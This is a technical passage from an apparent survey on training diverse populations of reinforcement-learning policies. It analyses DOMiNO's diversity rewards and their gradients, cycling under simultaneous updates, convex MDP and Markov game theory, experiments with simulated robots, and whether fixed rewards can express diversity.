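with equality when the guesses are exact. If the classifier stays fixed, the left side is linear in every occupancy measure, so maximising it is ordinary reinforcement learning. Suppose the classifier starts out exact. Training the policies on its frozen guesses then raises the left side or leaves it unchanged, and the mutual information can't end up lower than it started. An inaccurate classifier doesn't give this guarantee.

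In *Dual-Force*, Kolev, Vlastelica and Martius (2025) describe the problems with this approach when policies learn from recorded data without acting in the environment. The policy estimates are then less accurate, the reward keeps changing, and the classifier often has difficulty distinguishing the policies. *Dual-Force* replaces the classifier-based reward with one based on successor features.

Classifiers are still used to train many policies at once. *Rethinking Policy Diversity in Ensemble Policy Gradient in Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a method in which several follower policies explore close to a leader. Staying close stabilizes training but also pulls the followers towards one another. To counter this, a classifier learns to tell which policy produced a state-action pair, and the followers, but not the leader, get an extra reward based on its loss.

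Like mutual information itself, the classifier-based reward stops growing once the policies are easy to tell apart. In their paper on successor features, Zahavy and colleagues tested a version that computes the classifier's guesses from successor features. It produced less variety on the walker tasks than the correlation rewards did. They suspect that policies trained for the task were already distinguishable, so the reward did little to change them.

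### DOMiNO's nearest-neighbour reward

DOMiNO's main objective adds up half the squared distance from each policy to its nearest neighbour. Write j(i) for the nearest neighbour of policy i. Zahavy and colleagues define the diversity reward as the gradient of the whole objective, but they then differentiate only policy i's own distance. The published reward is

rᵢ(s, a) = φ(s, a) · (ψᵢ − ψ_{j(i)}).

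This leaves out part of the gradient. Policy i may also be the nearest neighbour of other policies, and then moving it changes their distances too. The full gradient is

φ(s, a) · [ (ψᵢ − ψ_{j(i)}) + Σ (ψᵢ − ψₖ) ],

where the sum runs over every policy k whose nearest neighbour is policy i. With only two policies, each is the other's nearest neighbour, so the missing part equals the published part and the omission just halves the reward. With three or more, it can reverse the reward's direction.

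Consider again three policies on a line, where action a has the feature 1 and action b has the feature 0, and place them at 0, 0.3 and 1. The middle policy's nearest neighbour is at 0, so the published reward is 0.3 for a and 0 for b, which pushes the middle policy to the right. But the middle policy is also the nearest neighbour of both others. Moving it to the right increases its distance from the policy at 0, which adds another 0.3, and reduces its distance from the policy at 1, which adds −0.7. The full gradient is

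0.3 + 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.1,

which pushes the middle policy to the left.

Evaluating the objective directly gives the same answer. When the middle policy is at x, with x less than 1/2, the objective is ½[2x² + (1 − x)²]. Its slope is 3x − 1, which is −0.1 at x = 0.3. If the middle policy follows the published reward from 0.3 to 0.33, the objective falls from 0.335 to 0.333. The other two policies do not offset this loss, because their published rewards keep them at 0 and 1, the ends of the range.

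The code that Zahavy and colleagues provide has the same omission. For each policy, it finds the nearest other policy, subtracts the two average feature vectors, takes the inner product with φ and divides by the number of features. It never checks which other policies have this one as their nearest neighbour. The division only changes the scale, so the middle policy still moves to the right.

The published reward encourages each policy to move away from its nearest neighbour, regardless of the effect on the others. No single objective has these rewards as its gradient. In the example, the reward of the policy at 1 depends on where the middle policy is, but the middle policy's reward does not depend on the exact position of the policy at 1. If the rewards were the gradient of a smooth function, the dependence would go both ways, because the function's mixed second derivatives are equal.

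In this example, though, the omission improves the result. The full gradient moves the middle policy left from 0.3 until it duplicates the policy at 0, whereas the published reward moves it right until the three policies are evenly spaced. The stated objective favors duplicates, and the published reward happens to avoid them. DOMiNO's varied walkers are therefore evidence for the published reward, but they don't show whether the full gradient would have done as well.

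DOMiNO trains one policy on the task reward alone, so that policy gets no reward for moving away from its nearest neighbour. The other policies' rewards also leave out the distance between the two, so the first policy's term in the objective affects no policy's reward.

When two neighbours are equally near, the minimum has a kink, so no gradient exists. Zahavy and colleagues call this case rare and use the published reward anyway. In the example, however, the published reward leads the middle policy to such a tie, at x = 1/2. The policy's reward for a changes from 0.5 just left of that point to −0.5 just right of it.

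### The Van der Waals reward

In the Van der Waals variant, policy i's term has the derivative ℓᵢ(1 − (ℓᵢ/ℓ₀)³) with respect to its nearest-neighbour distance ℓᵢ, where ℓ₀ is the target. The derivative of ℓᵢ with respect to dᵢ(s, a) is φ(s, a) · (ψᵢ − ψ_{j(i)})/ℓᵢ. Multiplying the two cancels ℓᵢ and gives the published reward,

rᵢ(s, a) = (1 − (ℓᵢ/ℓ₀)³) φ(s, a) · (ψᵢ − ψ_{j(i)}).

The factor in front makes the reward push policies apart when they are closer than the target distance and pull them together when they are farther apart. Zahavy and colleagues chose the objective's coefficients so that differentiating it leaves no other constants. They also tried several other powers for the two forces and found little effect on the final diversity or task reward, although some combinations took longer to reach the same diversity.

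This reward also leaves out the terms for policies that have policy i as their nearest neighbour. Depending on the target, this omission can change the direction of the push on a policy or only its strength. With the three policies at 0, 0.3 and 1 and a target of 0.5, the published reward pushes the middle policy to the right with strength 0.24, and the full gradient pushes it the same way with strength 1.69. The policy at 1 is further from its neighbour than the target, so its missing term also favours a move to the right. With a target of 2, every distance is too short, so that term favours a move to the left and the conflict returns. The published reward then pushes the middle policy to the right with strength 0.30, while the full gradient pushes it to the left with strength 0.07.

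When every policy is exactly ℓ₀ from its nearest neighbour, the published reward and the full gradient are both zero, so the omission makes no difference there. This may be why DOMiNO still reached its targets in one experiment despite the omission. Zahavy and colleagues added the Van der Waals reward to the task reward without any return requirement, and with a target of 0.25 the measured diversity was about 0.25 for every set size.

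Later methods keep the same form. Braun and colleagues train robot-arm policies with DOMiNO's nearest-neighbour reward and describe it as the gradient of their objective. Kolev and colleagues use the Van der Waals reward and describe it the same way. Their supporting lemma differentiates half the squared distance between two policies, with one held fixed. The lemma is correct for a single pair, but it does not cover a sum in which one policy can be the nearest neighbour of several others.

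## Training a population on a reward that changes as the policies change

Most reinforcement learning programs reuse what they learned earlier, which works because the reward stays the same. A gradient reward changes whenever the policies change, so some of what was learned becomes wrong. If several policies change at once, each may also adapt to behaviour that the others have already given up. The worked numbers and derivations below come from a published source only where the text names one.

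### What goes out of date

A typical program stores past experience in a replay buffer and trains on it many times. In the previous section's example with half the squared distance and p₁ = 0.7, policy 1's reward for action a fell from 0.3 to −0.2 when policy 2 moved from 0.4 to 0.9. If the program stored the 0.3 before that move and trains on it afterwards, policy 1 will take action a more often and get closer to policy 2.

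DOMiNO avoids this problem by storing each step's features instead of its diversity reward. When it trains on old experience, it recomputes the reward from the latest average feature vectors. This matters because most of its training data is old. Zahavy and colleagues list a batch size of 600 for stored experience and 6 for new experience.

The average feature vectors lag too. At each update, DOMiNO keeps 99% of the old average and takes 1% from new data, so old data loses half its weight after about 69 updates. Suppose again that policy 1 stays at 0.7 while policy 2 jumps from 0.4 to 0.9. Policy 2's running average takes 92 updates to pass 0.7, and until then policy 1's reward still favours a. In practice a policy changes gradually, so the lag does less harm than in this example. Giving new data more weight would reduce the lag but make the average noisier. DOMiNO does this for the average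 task reward that controls the Lagrange multipliers, keeping only 90% of the old average at each update.

All the running averages start at the same vector, so the differences between them, and every policy's diversity reward, are zero until chance differences in behaviour make the averages diverge. If the features come from the policy's own network, they also change during training, so the running average mixes old features with new ones.

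Value estimates can take much longer to correct. A value estimate predicts the discounted sum of future rewards from a state. With a discount factor of 0.99, a policy that earns 0.3 at every step has a value of 30. If the reward drops to −0.2, the correct value becomes −20. A common update rule moves the old estimate towards a target, which is the new reward plus 0.99 times the estimate for the next state. Here the target is −0.2 + 0.99 × 30 = 29.5, so moving a tenth of the way towards it changes the estimate only from 30 to 29.95. At this rate, the error takes almost 700 updates to halve. With a single state, the error is the same for both actions and does not affect the choice between them, but when actions lead to different states, out-of-date values can make the wrong action look better.

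DOMiNO estimates the values of the task reward and the diversity reward separately, and combines them when it updates the policy. Zahavy and colleagues found this more stable because the two values can have different scales. Separate estimates also remain valid when the Lagrange multiplier changes, because the multiplier affects only their weights.

Even the return requirement moves, because it is a fraction of the first policy's return and rises as that policy improves.

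What a policy learns about how the environment responds to actions stays accurate, because each policy trains in its own copy. In *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, Zahavy and colleagues use this property to study UCRL2, an algorithm that learns the transition probabilities and plans with an optimistic estimate of them. They show that it still works when the reward changes between episodes, provided that the rewards are bounded and the algorithm knows the current one. Its average shortfall from the best policy for each episode's reward shrinks roughly as 1/√K over K episodes. They conjecture that other reinforcement learning algorithms can also handle a known, changing reward.

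### When both policies respond at once

Keeping every estimate up to date is not enough if the policies change together. Take the negative correlation between two policies in the two-action example, F = −d₁ · d₂. The gradient rewards are

r₁ = −d₂ and r₂ = −d₁,

so each policy pays a penalty for the actions that the other one takes.

If both policies start by always taking a, each earns −1 for a and 0 for b, so the best response for each is always to take b. If both switch at the same time, they reach (b, b). Now b earns −1 and a earns 0, so both switch back. The population alternates between (a, a) and (b, b) forever, and F stays at −1, its lowest value, even though each policy switches to the best response to the other's previous policy.

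Averaging each policy over time does not produce a diverse pair. Each policy takes action a in half of the rounds, so each has an average p of 0.5. The two averaged policies are therefore identical and have F = −0.5, while a diverse pair has F = 0.

Policies that start out different can also enter this cycle. From (0.9, 0.8), for example, each policy's best response is to always take b. The cycle occurs whenever both probabilities are above 0.5 or both are below it. If one is above and the other below, the policies don't cycle. For example, (0.7, 0.2) moves to (1, 0) and stays there.

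Computing each reward from the average of all the other policy's earlier behaviour might reduce the cycling, but it doesn't guarantee that the policies will differ. After one round at (a, a) and one at (b, b), both averages are 0.5, so the two actions earn the same reward. If the policies break the tie in the same way, they remain identical.

Small steps work better. The slope of F in p₁ is 1 − 2p₂, and the slope in p₂ is 1 − 2p₁. Suppose each policy repeatedly adds a tenth of its slope to its probability, starting from (0.9, 0.8). Both probabilities fall at first, because each policy's slope is negative while the other takes a more than half the time. Once p₂ drops below 0.5, p₁ starts to rise while p₂ keeps falling. After ten steps they are at 0.85 and 0.23.

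If the two policies start exactly equal, small simultaneous steps keep them equal and lead both to 0.5, where both slopes are zero. But the randomness of training would normally make them differ, and any difference, however small, grows by a fifth at each step.

Squared distance doesn't have the cycling problem because simultaneous best responses cannot lower it, as explained in the previous section. From (0.7, 0.6), both policies move straight to the best pair, (1, 0).

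### Improving one policy at a time

Updating the policies in turn also ends the cycle. If training starts again from (a, a) and policy 1 responds first, policy 1 switches to b and F rises from −1 to 0. Policy 2 now earns 0 for a and −1 for b, so it keeps a, and training stops at the diverse pair (b, a).

This works because all the policies share one objective, F. If each policy changes only when that raises F, with the others held fixed, every update improves the score of the whole population. In a general game, by contrast, one player's improvement can lower another's payoff, and the players can keep reacting to each other without ever settling. The return requirement does not interfere, since it applies to each policy separately.

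Suppose also that F is convex in each policy's occupancy measure. Then we only need to consider deterministic policies, and a finite environment has finitely many of them. Each change raises F, so the population can never return to an earlier state, and the process must stop. It stops when no change to a single policy would raise F.

Each update has to raise F, not just the policy's return under a frozen reward. If F is convex in the policy's occupancy measure, a full best response that raises this return also raises F. With pooled entropy, a full best response can overshoot and lower F, so the policy has to take a small step or check F before accepting the change. In practice, training also has to estimate F from samples, so an update that seems to raise F may lower it slightly.

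Even with exact calculations, training may stop at a population that is not the best one. For example, suppose a robot with a single state can lean in one of four directions. Two features describe the lean, with values (−2, 0) for left, (2, 0) for right, (0, −2.5) for back and (0, 2.5) for forward. If one policy always leans left and the other always leans right, the squared distance between them is 16. If only one of them changes to forward or back, the squared distance falls to 10.25. Neither policy can increase the distance alone, but if one changed to forward and the other to back, the squared distance would be 25.

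The robot's final pair of policies depends on where training starts and which policy is updated first. If policy 2 starts by leaning left, policy 1 learns to lean right, and training gets stuck at that worse pair. If policy 2 starts by leaning forward, policy 1 learns to lean back, which gives the best available pair. Running the procedure from several starting points and keeping the best result would reduce the risk of getting stuck, but it would require more training.

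### The guarantee for convex objectives

The theory of convex MDPs offers a much stronger guarantee than this, but for a different class of problems. *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* treats minimising a convex function f of one policy's occupancy measure as a two-player game, in which one player chooses the policy and the other chooses a cost for each state-action pair.

The game rests on a fact about convex functions. At any point, the height of a convex function equals that of the highest flat function that stays below it everywhere. (On a graph of one variable, the flat functions are straight lines.) In symbols,

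f(d) = max over λ of [ λ · d − f*(λ) ],

where λ is a list of costs, one per state-action pair. The quantity f*(λ), called the Fenchel conjugate, is the largest value of λ · y − f(y) over all y. Subtracting it lowers the flat function λ · d until it just touches f from below.

The cost player chooses λ to maximise the bracket, and the policy player chooses d to minimise it. For a given λ, the second term is constant, so the policy player only has to minimise λ · d, which is ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward −λ.

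The players repeat this for K rounds. A simple rule for the cost player, called Follow the Leader, sets λ to the gradient of f at the average of all the earlier occupancy measures. For example, suppose the two-action policy should imitate an expert that takes a 70% of the time, and f is the squared distance from the expert. The reward then favours a whenever the average probability of a so far is below 0.7, and b whenever it is above. If the first policy always takes a, the best responses run

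a, b, a, a, b, a, a, b, a, a.

After ten rounds, seven of the policies take a and three take b, so their average takes a with probability exactly 0.7, as the expert does. No single policy imitates the expert, because each one always takes the same action, and the next one will too.

To measure how quickly the average approaches the optimum, Zahavy and colleagues use each player's average regret. This is how much worse the player did per round than it would have done with the best single choice in hindsight. They apply a theorem from earlier work, by which the value of f at the average occupancy measure exceeds the minimum by at most the sum of the two players' average regrets. Suitable algorithms keep both regrets within a constant times 1/√K, so

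f(average of d¹, …, dᴷ) − min f ≤ O(1/√K).

Reducing this bound to a tenth of its size takes a hundred times as many rounds. To use the result, one can either recover a single policy from the average occupancy measure, using the division in the first section, or draw one of the K policies at random at the start of each episode.

The policy player does not have to solve each round completely. Zahavy and colleagues compare a method that solves each round to increasing accuracy with a version of UCRL2 that makes one update per round. The number of samples needed to come within ε of the minimum grows as 1/ε³ for the first method and 1/ε² for the second. Both figures assume that the cost player already has a good enough estimate of the occupancy measure. If they had to estimate it from new samples in every round, both methods would need about 1/ε³ samples.

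The guarantee doesn't hold for diversity because maximising a convex F means minimising −F, which is concave. When f isn't convex, the maximum over λ gives the largest convex function that stays below f, and the game minimises that function instead of f.

In the two-action example with squared distance, f = −2(p₁ − p₂)², and the largest convex function below it is

2|p₁ + p₂ − 1| − 2.

Its minimum is −2, which it reaches at every pair with p₁ + p₂ = 1. These include the diverse pairs (1, 0) and (0, 1), but also two identical policies with p = 0.5, which are a perfect solution of the game even though their squared distance is zero, the worst possible value in the original problem.

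Zahavy and colleagues note that the game still gives an upper and a lower bound on the optimal value when f is not convex. If the game ends at the clones in this example, the bounds are −2 and 0. These bounds add no information, because the squared distance always lies between 0 and 2.

The algorithm may still work without the guarantee. The DOMiNO paper concedes that its objectives fall outside the theory, but notes that algorithms from convex optimisation work well for training neural networks, which is also a non-convex problem. The method also departs from the theory by keeping the final policies instead of their average over training, and by using running averages that give less and less weight to early behaviour. Both departures suit diversity, since averaging can make different policies identical.

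Requiring a near-optimal return adds a third player, which adjusts the Lagrange multiplier. The paper on convex MDPs leaves the regret analysis of the resulting three-player game open, and the DOMiNO paper tests the game only by experiment. So DOMiNO's full procedure would have no proven guarantee even if its objective were convex.

### Freezing the earlier policies

Another way to keep the reward fixed while a policy trains is to finish each policy before starting the next. Zahavy and colleagues call this method Diverse Successive Policies in their paper on successor features. The first policy trains on the task reward alone, and its return determines the return required of the others. In each later round, the program computes a diversity reward from the successor features of the finished policies. It then trains a new policy on that reward, subject to the return requirement, measures the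 new policy's successor features and adds it to the set.

With the correlation rewards, the diversity reward stays fixed for the whole round, so the program can safely store it and no cycle can arise. The proof about fixed rewards still holds, because nobody could have written this reward down before the earlier rounds ended.

Within a round, the program still adjusts the Lagrange multiplier, so the weights on the task and diversity rewards change even when the rewards themselves are fixed. The version based on telling policies apart also uses the new policy's own average features, so its diversity reward changes as that policy learns. Zahavy and colleagues reset the running averages to zero between rounds.

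Once earlier policies are frozen, they cannot respond to later ones. If the leaning robot earns the same task reward in all four directions, the first policy may settle on any of them. If it leans left, the correlation reward for the second policy is 4 for right, 0 for forward and back, and −4 for left. The second policy learns to lean right, and the squared distance between the two is 16. If the first policy leans forward instead, the second leans back, and the squared distance is 25. The direction the first policy happens to learn therefore determines how diverse the pair can be, and no later round can change that direction.

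DOMiNO has a milder form of this limitation. It trains all its policies together, but the first one gets no diversity reward, so it doesn't learn to differ from the others.

In the DOMiNO paper, Zahavy and colleagues argue that training the policies together needs less data, because one network learns all of them in a single problem. At the start of each episode, the program draws a number from 1 to n at random and feeds it to the network, which then acts as the policy with that number. What one policy learns about balance, for example, may help the others. Zahavy and colleagues don't measure how much less data this needs than Diverse Successive Policies. Because the policies share a network, an update for one can also change the others slightly.

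### Convex Markov games

A population trained together resembles the players in a game, and recent work has extended convex MDPs to games. In a Markov game, several players act in one environment, each with its own reward. *Convex Markov Games* (Gemp, Haupt and colleagues, 2025) lets each player's utility be any continuous function that is concave in that player's own occupancy measure. *Convex Markov Games and Beyond* (Barakat, Panageas and Varvitsiotis, 2026) allows the utility to depend on all the players' occupancy measures, but requires it to be concave in all of them together.

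Both papers study Nash equilibria, in which no player can gain by changing its policy alone. Gemp and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists in which each player uses a single policy, which may choose actions at random. This is unsurprising for a population with a shared objective F, because no policy can raise F alone when the population already has the highest F.

An equilibrium need not be diverse, either. With negative correlation in the two-action example, (a, b) and (b, a) are equilibria, but so is the pair of identical policies with p = 0.5. If one policy chooses each action half the time, the other gets the same reward whatever it does, so neither can gain by changing.

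The table shows which shared objectives meet the two assumptions, treating F as the utility of every player. A linear function counts as concave.

| Objective | Concave in each policy's own occupancy measure | Concave in all of them together | Can clones be optimal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative correlation | Yes | No | In some environments |
| Summed squared distances | No | No | No |
| Mutual information | No | No | No |
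| Pooled entropy | Yes | Yes | Always |

Pooled entropy is the only objective in the table that is concave in all the occupancy measures together, and the only one that clones can always maximise. The first property implies the second for any symmetric objective F, meaning one that doesn't change when the policies are reordered. To see why, let (x₁, …, xₙ) be an optimal population. Shifting every policy one slot along, with the last moving to the first slot, until each has been in every slot gives n populations with the same score. Their average has the mean of x₁, …, xₙ in every slot, so it is a clone population. Because F is concave in all the occupancy measures together, this clone population scores at least as high as the n populations, so it is also optimal.

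Therefore, no symmetric objective that rules out clones can satisfy the assumption of Barakat and colleagues. They acknowledge that the assumption excludes some objectives, such as the product of two occupancy measures, λ₁λ₂. Negative correlation is the same product with a minus sign, so it violates the assumption for the same reason.

The paper does include terms with "diversity" in their names. The "consensus/diversity" term penalises a player by the KL divergence of its occupancy measure from the population average. A player maximises this term by matching the average, so the term rewards similarity. Reversing the sign would reward difference but make the term convex, which the theory does not allow. Another term, labelled a diversity penalty, depends only on the other players' policies, so it can change a player's utility but gives that player no reason to act differently.

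Within these limits, Barakat and colleagues prove that an equilibrium exists and, for some games, show how quickly players can reach one. In these games, a single function gives every player's gain from changing its policy, as happens when all the players share one objective. If the players follow exact gradients at the same time, they reach an equilibrium to within an error of ε in a number of steps that grows as 1/ε². If they have to estimate the gradients from their own experience, the number of samples grows as 1/ε⁵. A simulator that can start from any chosen state reduces this to about 1/ε⁴.

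For a population in separate copies of the environment, the assumption would make the result even stronger. If a smooth function is concave in all the occupancy measures together, and each policy can choose its occupancy measure independently of the others, then a population is a global optimum whenever changing any one policy cannot increase the function. The theory therefore gives its strongest guarantee for the objectives that identical policies can maximise.

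Gemp and colleagues also compare updating the players simultaneously to updating them in turn. In one of their tests, based on the El Farol bar problem, three players decide each night whether to go to a bar. A player gets 2 for going if fewer than three people are there, 0 for going if all three are there, and 1 for staying at home. When the players update in turn, one learns to go every night while the other two alternate. Gemp and colleagues' own algorithm makes all three players go with probability 0.707, regardless of what happened the night before.

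In the symmetric solution, each player gets 1 per night on average, whether they go or stay at home. When the players take different roles, they get 2, 1.5 and 1.5. Gemp and colleagues start all the players with the same policy, so an update that treats them alike cannot make their policies differ. Updating the players in turn probably helps because each can respond to the previous player's change. Gemp and colleagues report that this converged faster than updating simultaneously, though they say their algorithm is not guaranteed to converge. The example is only suggestive for populations, because its players share an environment and have separate payoffs.

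### Experiments with simulated robots

Experiments can show whether training on a changing reward produces varied policies that do their task well. The claim that diversity can't be written as a fixed reward for each policy is a theorem about objectives. It holds however well training works, so these experiments can't test it.

Zahavy and colleagues evaluate the variety produced by Diverse Successive Policies by eye. They publish videos and give no diversity scores because, they argue, no single measure of diversity has general support. A simulated dog that always learned to stand on four legs without a diversity reward found several ways of standing on three legs when given one. A simulated walker learned to walk with high knees or with one leg raised, and all but one of its policies earned the required 90% of the first policy's return. In simpler tasks, a new policy often just mirrored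 an earlier one, for example by swinging a pole anticlockwise instead of clockwise.

When Zahavy and colleagues estimated ψ with discounted successor features in those tests, the early part of each episode had too much weight, and the policies became less varied over the episode as a whole. For DOMiNO, however, they found no significant difference between discounted features and plain averages, possibly because DOMiNO's network predicts the discounted features from each state the policy visits.

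In the DOMiNO paper, Zahavy and colleagues compare the return and diversity produced by four ways of combining the task reward with the same nearest-neighbour diversity reward. They use sets of ten policies on the walker's standing task, try a range of settings for each method, and train each setting with five random seeds. DOMiNO adjusts a Lagrange multiplier for each policy, and its only setting in this comparison is the required fraction of the first policy's return. A simpler method adds the two rewards with fixed weights and has no return requirement. SMERL, a method by other researchers, gives the diversity reward only while a policy meets the return requirement, and a reversed version gives the task reward only while it doesn't.

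The diversity reward changes during training in all four cases. The method with fixed weights fixes only the balance between the two rewards, so it does not test fixed rewards.

With fixed weights, the results jumped from varied policies with poor returns to good policies with almost no variety, with little in between. Convexity may explain the jump. In the earlier calculation with task rewards of 3 and 1, the best pair was (a, a) for every diversity weight below 1 and one of the fully separated pairs for every weight above 1. No weight made an intermediate pair the best one. With DOMiNO, lowering the required return increased diversity smoothly.

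In the walking task, however, a lower requirement did not always give more diversity. Zahavy and colleagues suggest that the multiplier keeps each policy's return close to the minimum allowed, and that there may be fewer stable ways to walk at half speed than at full speed. Larger sets also had lower diversity scores, as expected, because the score measures the distance to the nearest policy.

SMERL could match DOMiNO with the right weight, but that weight was hard to find. A weight of 0.5 gave varied policies in a set of ten but no variety in sets of any other size. The reversed version of SMERL also needed tuning.

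In the tests described in the first section, the best of ten DOMiNO policies earned about 1.5 to 2 times as much reward as a single policy after large changes to the simulation. Zahavy and colleagues trained the ten policies with a 90% return requirement. They changed the simulated walker or its surroundings in four ways, and in a fifth test they made two joints stop responding for part of every 50 steps. They ran each chosen policy 40 more times to measure its reward, and repeated the procedure for 20 training runs.

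Under small changes, the chosen DOMiNO policy did only about as well as the single policy. Under large changes, the ratio can overstate DOMiNO's advantage, because it also rises when the single policy does badly. Every method's return fell as the changes grew, but DOMiNO's fell more slowly.

To test whether the advantage came simply from choosing the best of ten policies, Zahavy and colleagues also trained ten policies without a diversity reward and selected the best in the same way. These did no better than the single policy, because training produced much the same behaviour all ten times. The advantage of the diverse set therefore came from the differences between its policies. About 30 attempts in total, or three per policy, were enough to select one that beat the single policy.

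Zahavy and colleagues first compared DOMiNO with SMERL using a SMERL weight of 0.5, which they chose from its results in the unchanged environment. When they later tried other weights, SMERL with a weight of 1 adapted about as well as DOMiNO. They consider this reasonable, since both methods can solve the same constrained problem. DOMiNO's advantage over SMERL in these tests is therefore mainly that it has one fewer setting to tune.

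The tests also do not show how DOMiNO compares with other complete methods. The version of SMERL tested uses DOMiNO's diversity reward instead of its own, so the results cover only how the rewards are combined. Zahavy and colleagues say that they do not compare DOMiNO with earlier work or claim that it is better.

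## Reformulations that give the reward more information

The proof that fixed rewards cannot express diversity assumes that each policy's reward has no information about the other policies. A natural response is to give the reward more inputs, such as the policy's index, the current state of another policy, or statistics about the whole population. The constructions, derivations and numbers below are original unless the text names a source.

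### The policy's index

As DOMiNO does, one can write a population as a single policy with an extra input, an index z drawn with probability q(z) for each episode. The state becomes the pair (s, z), and the combined policy picks action a with probability π(a | s, z).

Since the population is now one policy in a larger environment, one might hope that a single fixed reward r(s, a, z) can express diversity. The combined policy visits (s, a, z) with frequency q(z) d_z(s, a), so its return is

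J = Σ q(z) Σ r(s, a, z) d_z(s, a),

where the first sum runs over indices and the second over state-action pairs. For each z, the numbers r(s, a, z) form a separate table. The combined reward is therefore just a list of indexed rewards with weights q(z), and the earlier proof already covers those.

In the two-action example, the combined policy has two states, z = 1 and z = 2, and the population is diverse if the policy takes different actions in them. This is the exclusive-or task of Abel and colleagues, where the environment has two states and a policy is acceptable if it takes each of two actions in exactly one state. They point out that if a reward makes both acceptable policies optimal, the two policies that take the same action in both states are also optimal.

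Skalse and Abate prove that optimal sets have to be built state by state. The value of an action is the return from taking it and acting optimally afterwards. These values are the same for every optimal policy, so whether an action is among the best in one state doesn't depend on what the policy does in another. If one optimal policy takes action a in states 1 and 2, and another takes b in both, then both actions are best in each state and all four combinations are optimal. When the states are pairs (s, z), the best actions for one index z don't depend on the actions for another, which gives the product-set theorem for Markov rewards.

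Abel and colleagues also give an algorithm that decides whether a suitable reward exists. It lists every policy that differs from an acceptable one by a single action. Then it solves a linear programme for a reward under which the acceptable policies tie and beat the listed policies by the largest possible margin ε. In the two-action example with equally likely indices, the listed policies are the clones (a, a) and (b, b). The returns of (a, b) and (b, a) add up to

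½ [r₁(a) + r₂(b) + r₁(b) + r₂(a)],

and the returns of the two clone pairs add up to the same four numbers. The diverse pairs therefore can't both beat both clone pairs, ε can't be positive, and the algorithm reports that no reward exists.

Abel and colleagues tested how common such tasks are by drawing random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, usually with four states and three actions. The share of sets that a reward could express fell as the policies within a set differed more. They caution that such trends may be specific to the environments they chose.

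For a single agent, a larger state can make it possible to express the exclusive-or task as a reward. Bowling and colleagues trace the original failure to their fifth axiom, under which adding the same first step to two histories can weaken a preference between them but never reverse it. The exclusive-or task violates this axiom because the better second action depends on the first. Bowling and colleagues report that later work resolved the example by constructing a new state. For instance, the state could record the agent's action in state 1, and the reward could be 1 if the action in state 2 is different.

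This remedy does not work for the index. The agent in the exclusive-or task visits both states in one episode, but an episode of the combined policy has only one index, so even a complete record of the episode does not show what the policy does under another index. History-dependent rewards have the same limitation.

### Several rewards with lower bounds

Another option is to keep the index and use several Markov rewards at once. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) counts a policy as acceptable if its return under each reward reaches a lower bound. In the exclusive-or task with γ = 0.9, one reward gives 1 for the second action and the other gives −1, with lower bounds of 2 and −8. The discounted number of times the agent takes the second action must therefore lie between 2 and 8. The two acceptable policies meet this condition, but a policy that never takes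 the action (a count of 0) or always takes it (a count of 10) fails.

Miura proves that suitable rewards and bounds exist exactly when no unacceptable policy has an occupancy measure that is a weighted average of the acceptable policies' occupancy measures. The occupancy measures of deterministic policies are corners of the polytope, so these policies always meet the condition unless an acceptable policy and an unacceptable one have the same occupancy measure. The proof uses at most one reward for each unacceptable policy, but a single reward can often exclude many of them.

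In the earlier example, ten policies should each take a different one of ten actions. Nearly 10 billion deterministic populations fail to do this, but ten rewards are enough to exclude them all. Reward k gives 1 to any policy that takes action k, and the population's total under each reward must be at least 1. The ten totals add up to 10, so each must be exactly 1, which means that deterministic policies must all take different actions.

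Identical stochastic policies can meet these bounds. If all ten policies choose uniformly among the ten actions, every total is again 1. In the two-action example, averaging the pairs (a, b) and (b, a) gives two identical policies with p = 0.5. Because returns are linear in the occupancy measures, this average meets any lower bounds that both diverse pairs meet, whatever the rewards.

Miura also shows that a single reward with a single bound is enough only if no average of acceptable policies equals an average of unacceptable ones. In the two-action example, the two diverse pairs and the two clone pairs have the same average, so a single reward fails even for deterministic policies.

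Lower bounds only sort populations into acceptable and unacceptable. To rank them, a designer could combine the returns J₁, …, J_k in a nonlinear function f(J₁, …, J_k). *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (Subramani, Williams and colleagues, 2023) compares 17 ways to specify an objective, including this one. As noted earlier, such a function can reproduce any set-level objective if it combines enough rewards, but f is not itself a reward. Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce the ranking by f only if some weighted sum of the original rewards also does. Subramani and colleagues suspect that the most expressive of the 17 approaches are all intractable to optimise in general.

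### A reward for the joint state

Suppose instead that the program runs two policies at once, each in its own copy of the environment, and gives both the reward k(s, s′), where s and s′ are the current states of the two copies. For example, k could be 1 if the states differ and 0 if they are the same. The function k never changes, and the reward is Markov if one treats the pair (s, s′) as the state.

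In the two-action example, the reward has to compare actions because there is only one state. If it pays 1 when the two actions differ, its expected value is

p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂,

which is 0.62 for the pair (0.7, 0.2). This is 1 plus the negative correlation, −0.38. A fixed joint reward therefore expresses negative correlation exactly in this example. It doesn't contradict the proof, because policy 2's payment now depends on what policy 1 does.

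With several states, however, the joint reward measures whether the policies are in different places at the same time. For example, suppose an agent moves from a start state to A or B, and can then stay or switch at every step. If one policy goes to A first, the other goes to B first, and both switch at every step after that, they are never in the same state after the start, so the joint reward is 1 at every later step. Each policy spends half its time in A and half in B in the long run, so their occupancy measures are identical under the average-reward definition. If both policies instead go to A first and then switch at every step, the occupancy measures are the same, but the joint reward is always 0. The joint reward is therefore not a function of the occupancy measures.

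Whether a difference in timing should count as diversity depends on the purpose. If two robots must not block the same doorway, the designer wants them there at different times. But a one-stride difference in timing between two gaits shouldn't count.

### Stopping each copy at its own time

Random stopping times remove the effect of timing for discounted occupancy measures. After each action, a copy stops with probability 1 − γ and otherwise continues. It stops at time t with probability (1 − γ)γᵗ, the weight of time t in the discounted occupancy measure, so the state-action pair x at which policy i stops has distribution dᵢ.

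The two copies stop independently. The program remembers the pair at which the first one stopped, waits for the other, and then makes a single payment k(x₁, x₂). The joint state now includes the remembered pair, so the reward is still fixed and Markov. Its expected value is

Σ d₁(x) d₂(y) k(x, y),  summed over all pairs x and y.

With k(x, y) = −φ(x) · φ(y), this equals −ψ₁ · ψ₂, the negative correlation of the successor features. The program should not discount the reward again, because the stopping rule already accounts for γ.

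The table compares the two methods in the environment with states A and B, using γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 for different states. The first column of numbers gives the discounted return multiplied by 1 − γ.

| Pair of policies | Same time | Independent stopping times |
|---|---|---|
| Both go to A first and then alternate | 0 | 0.584 |
| One goes to A first, the other to B, and both alternate | 0.9 | 0.586 |
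| One stays in A, the other in B | 0.9 | 0.99 |

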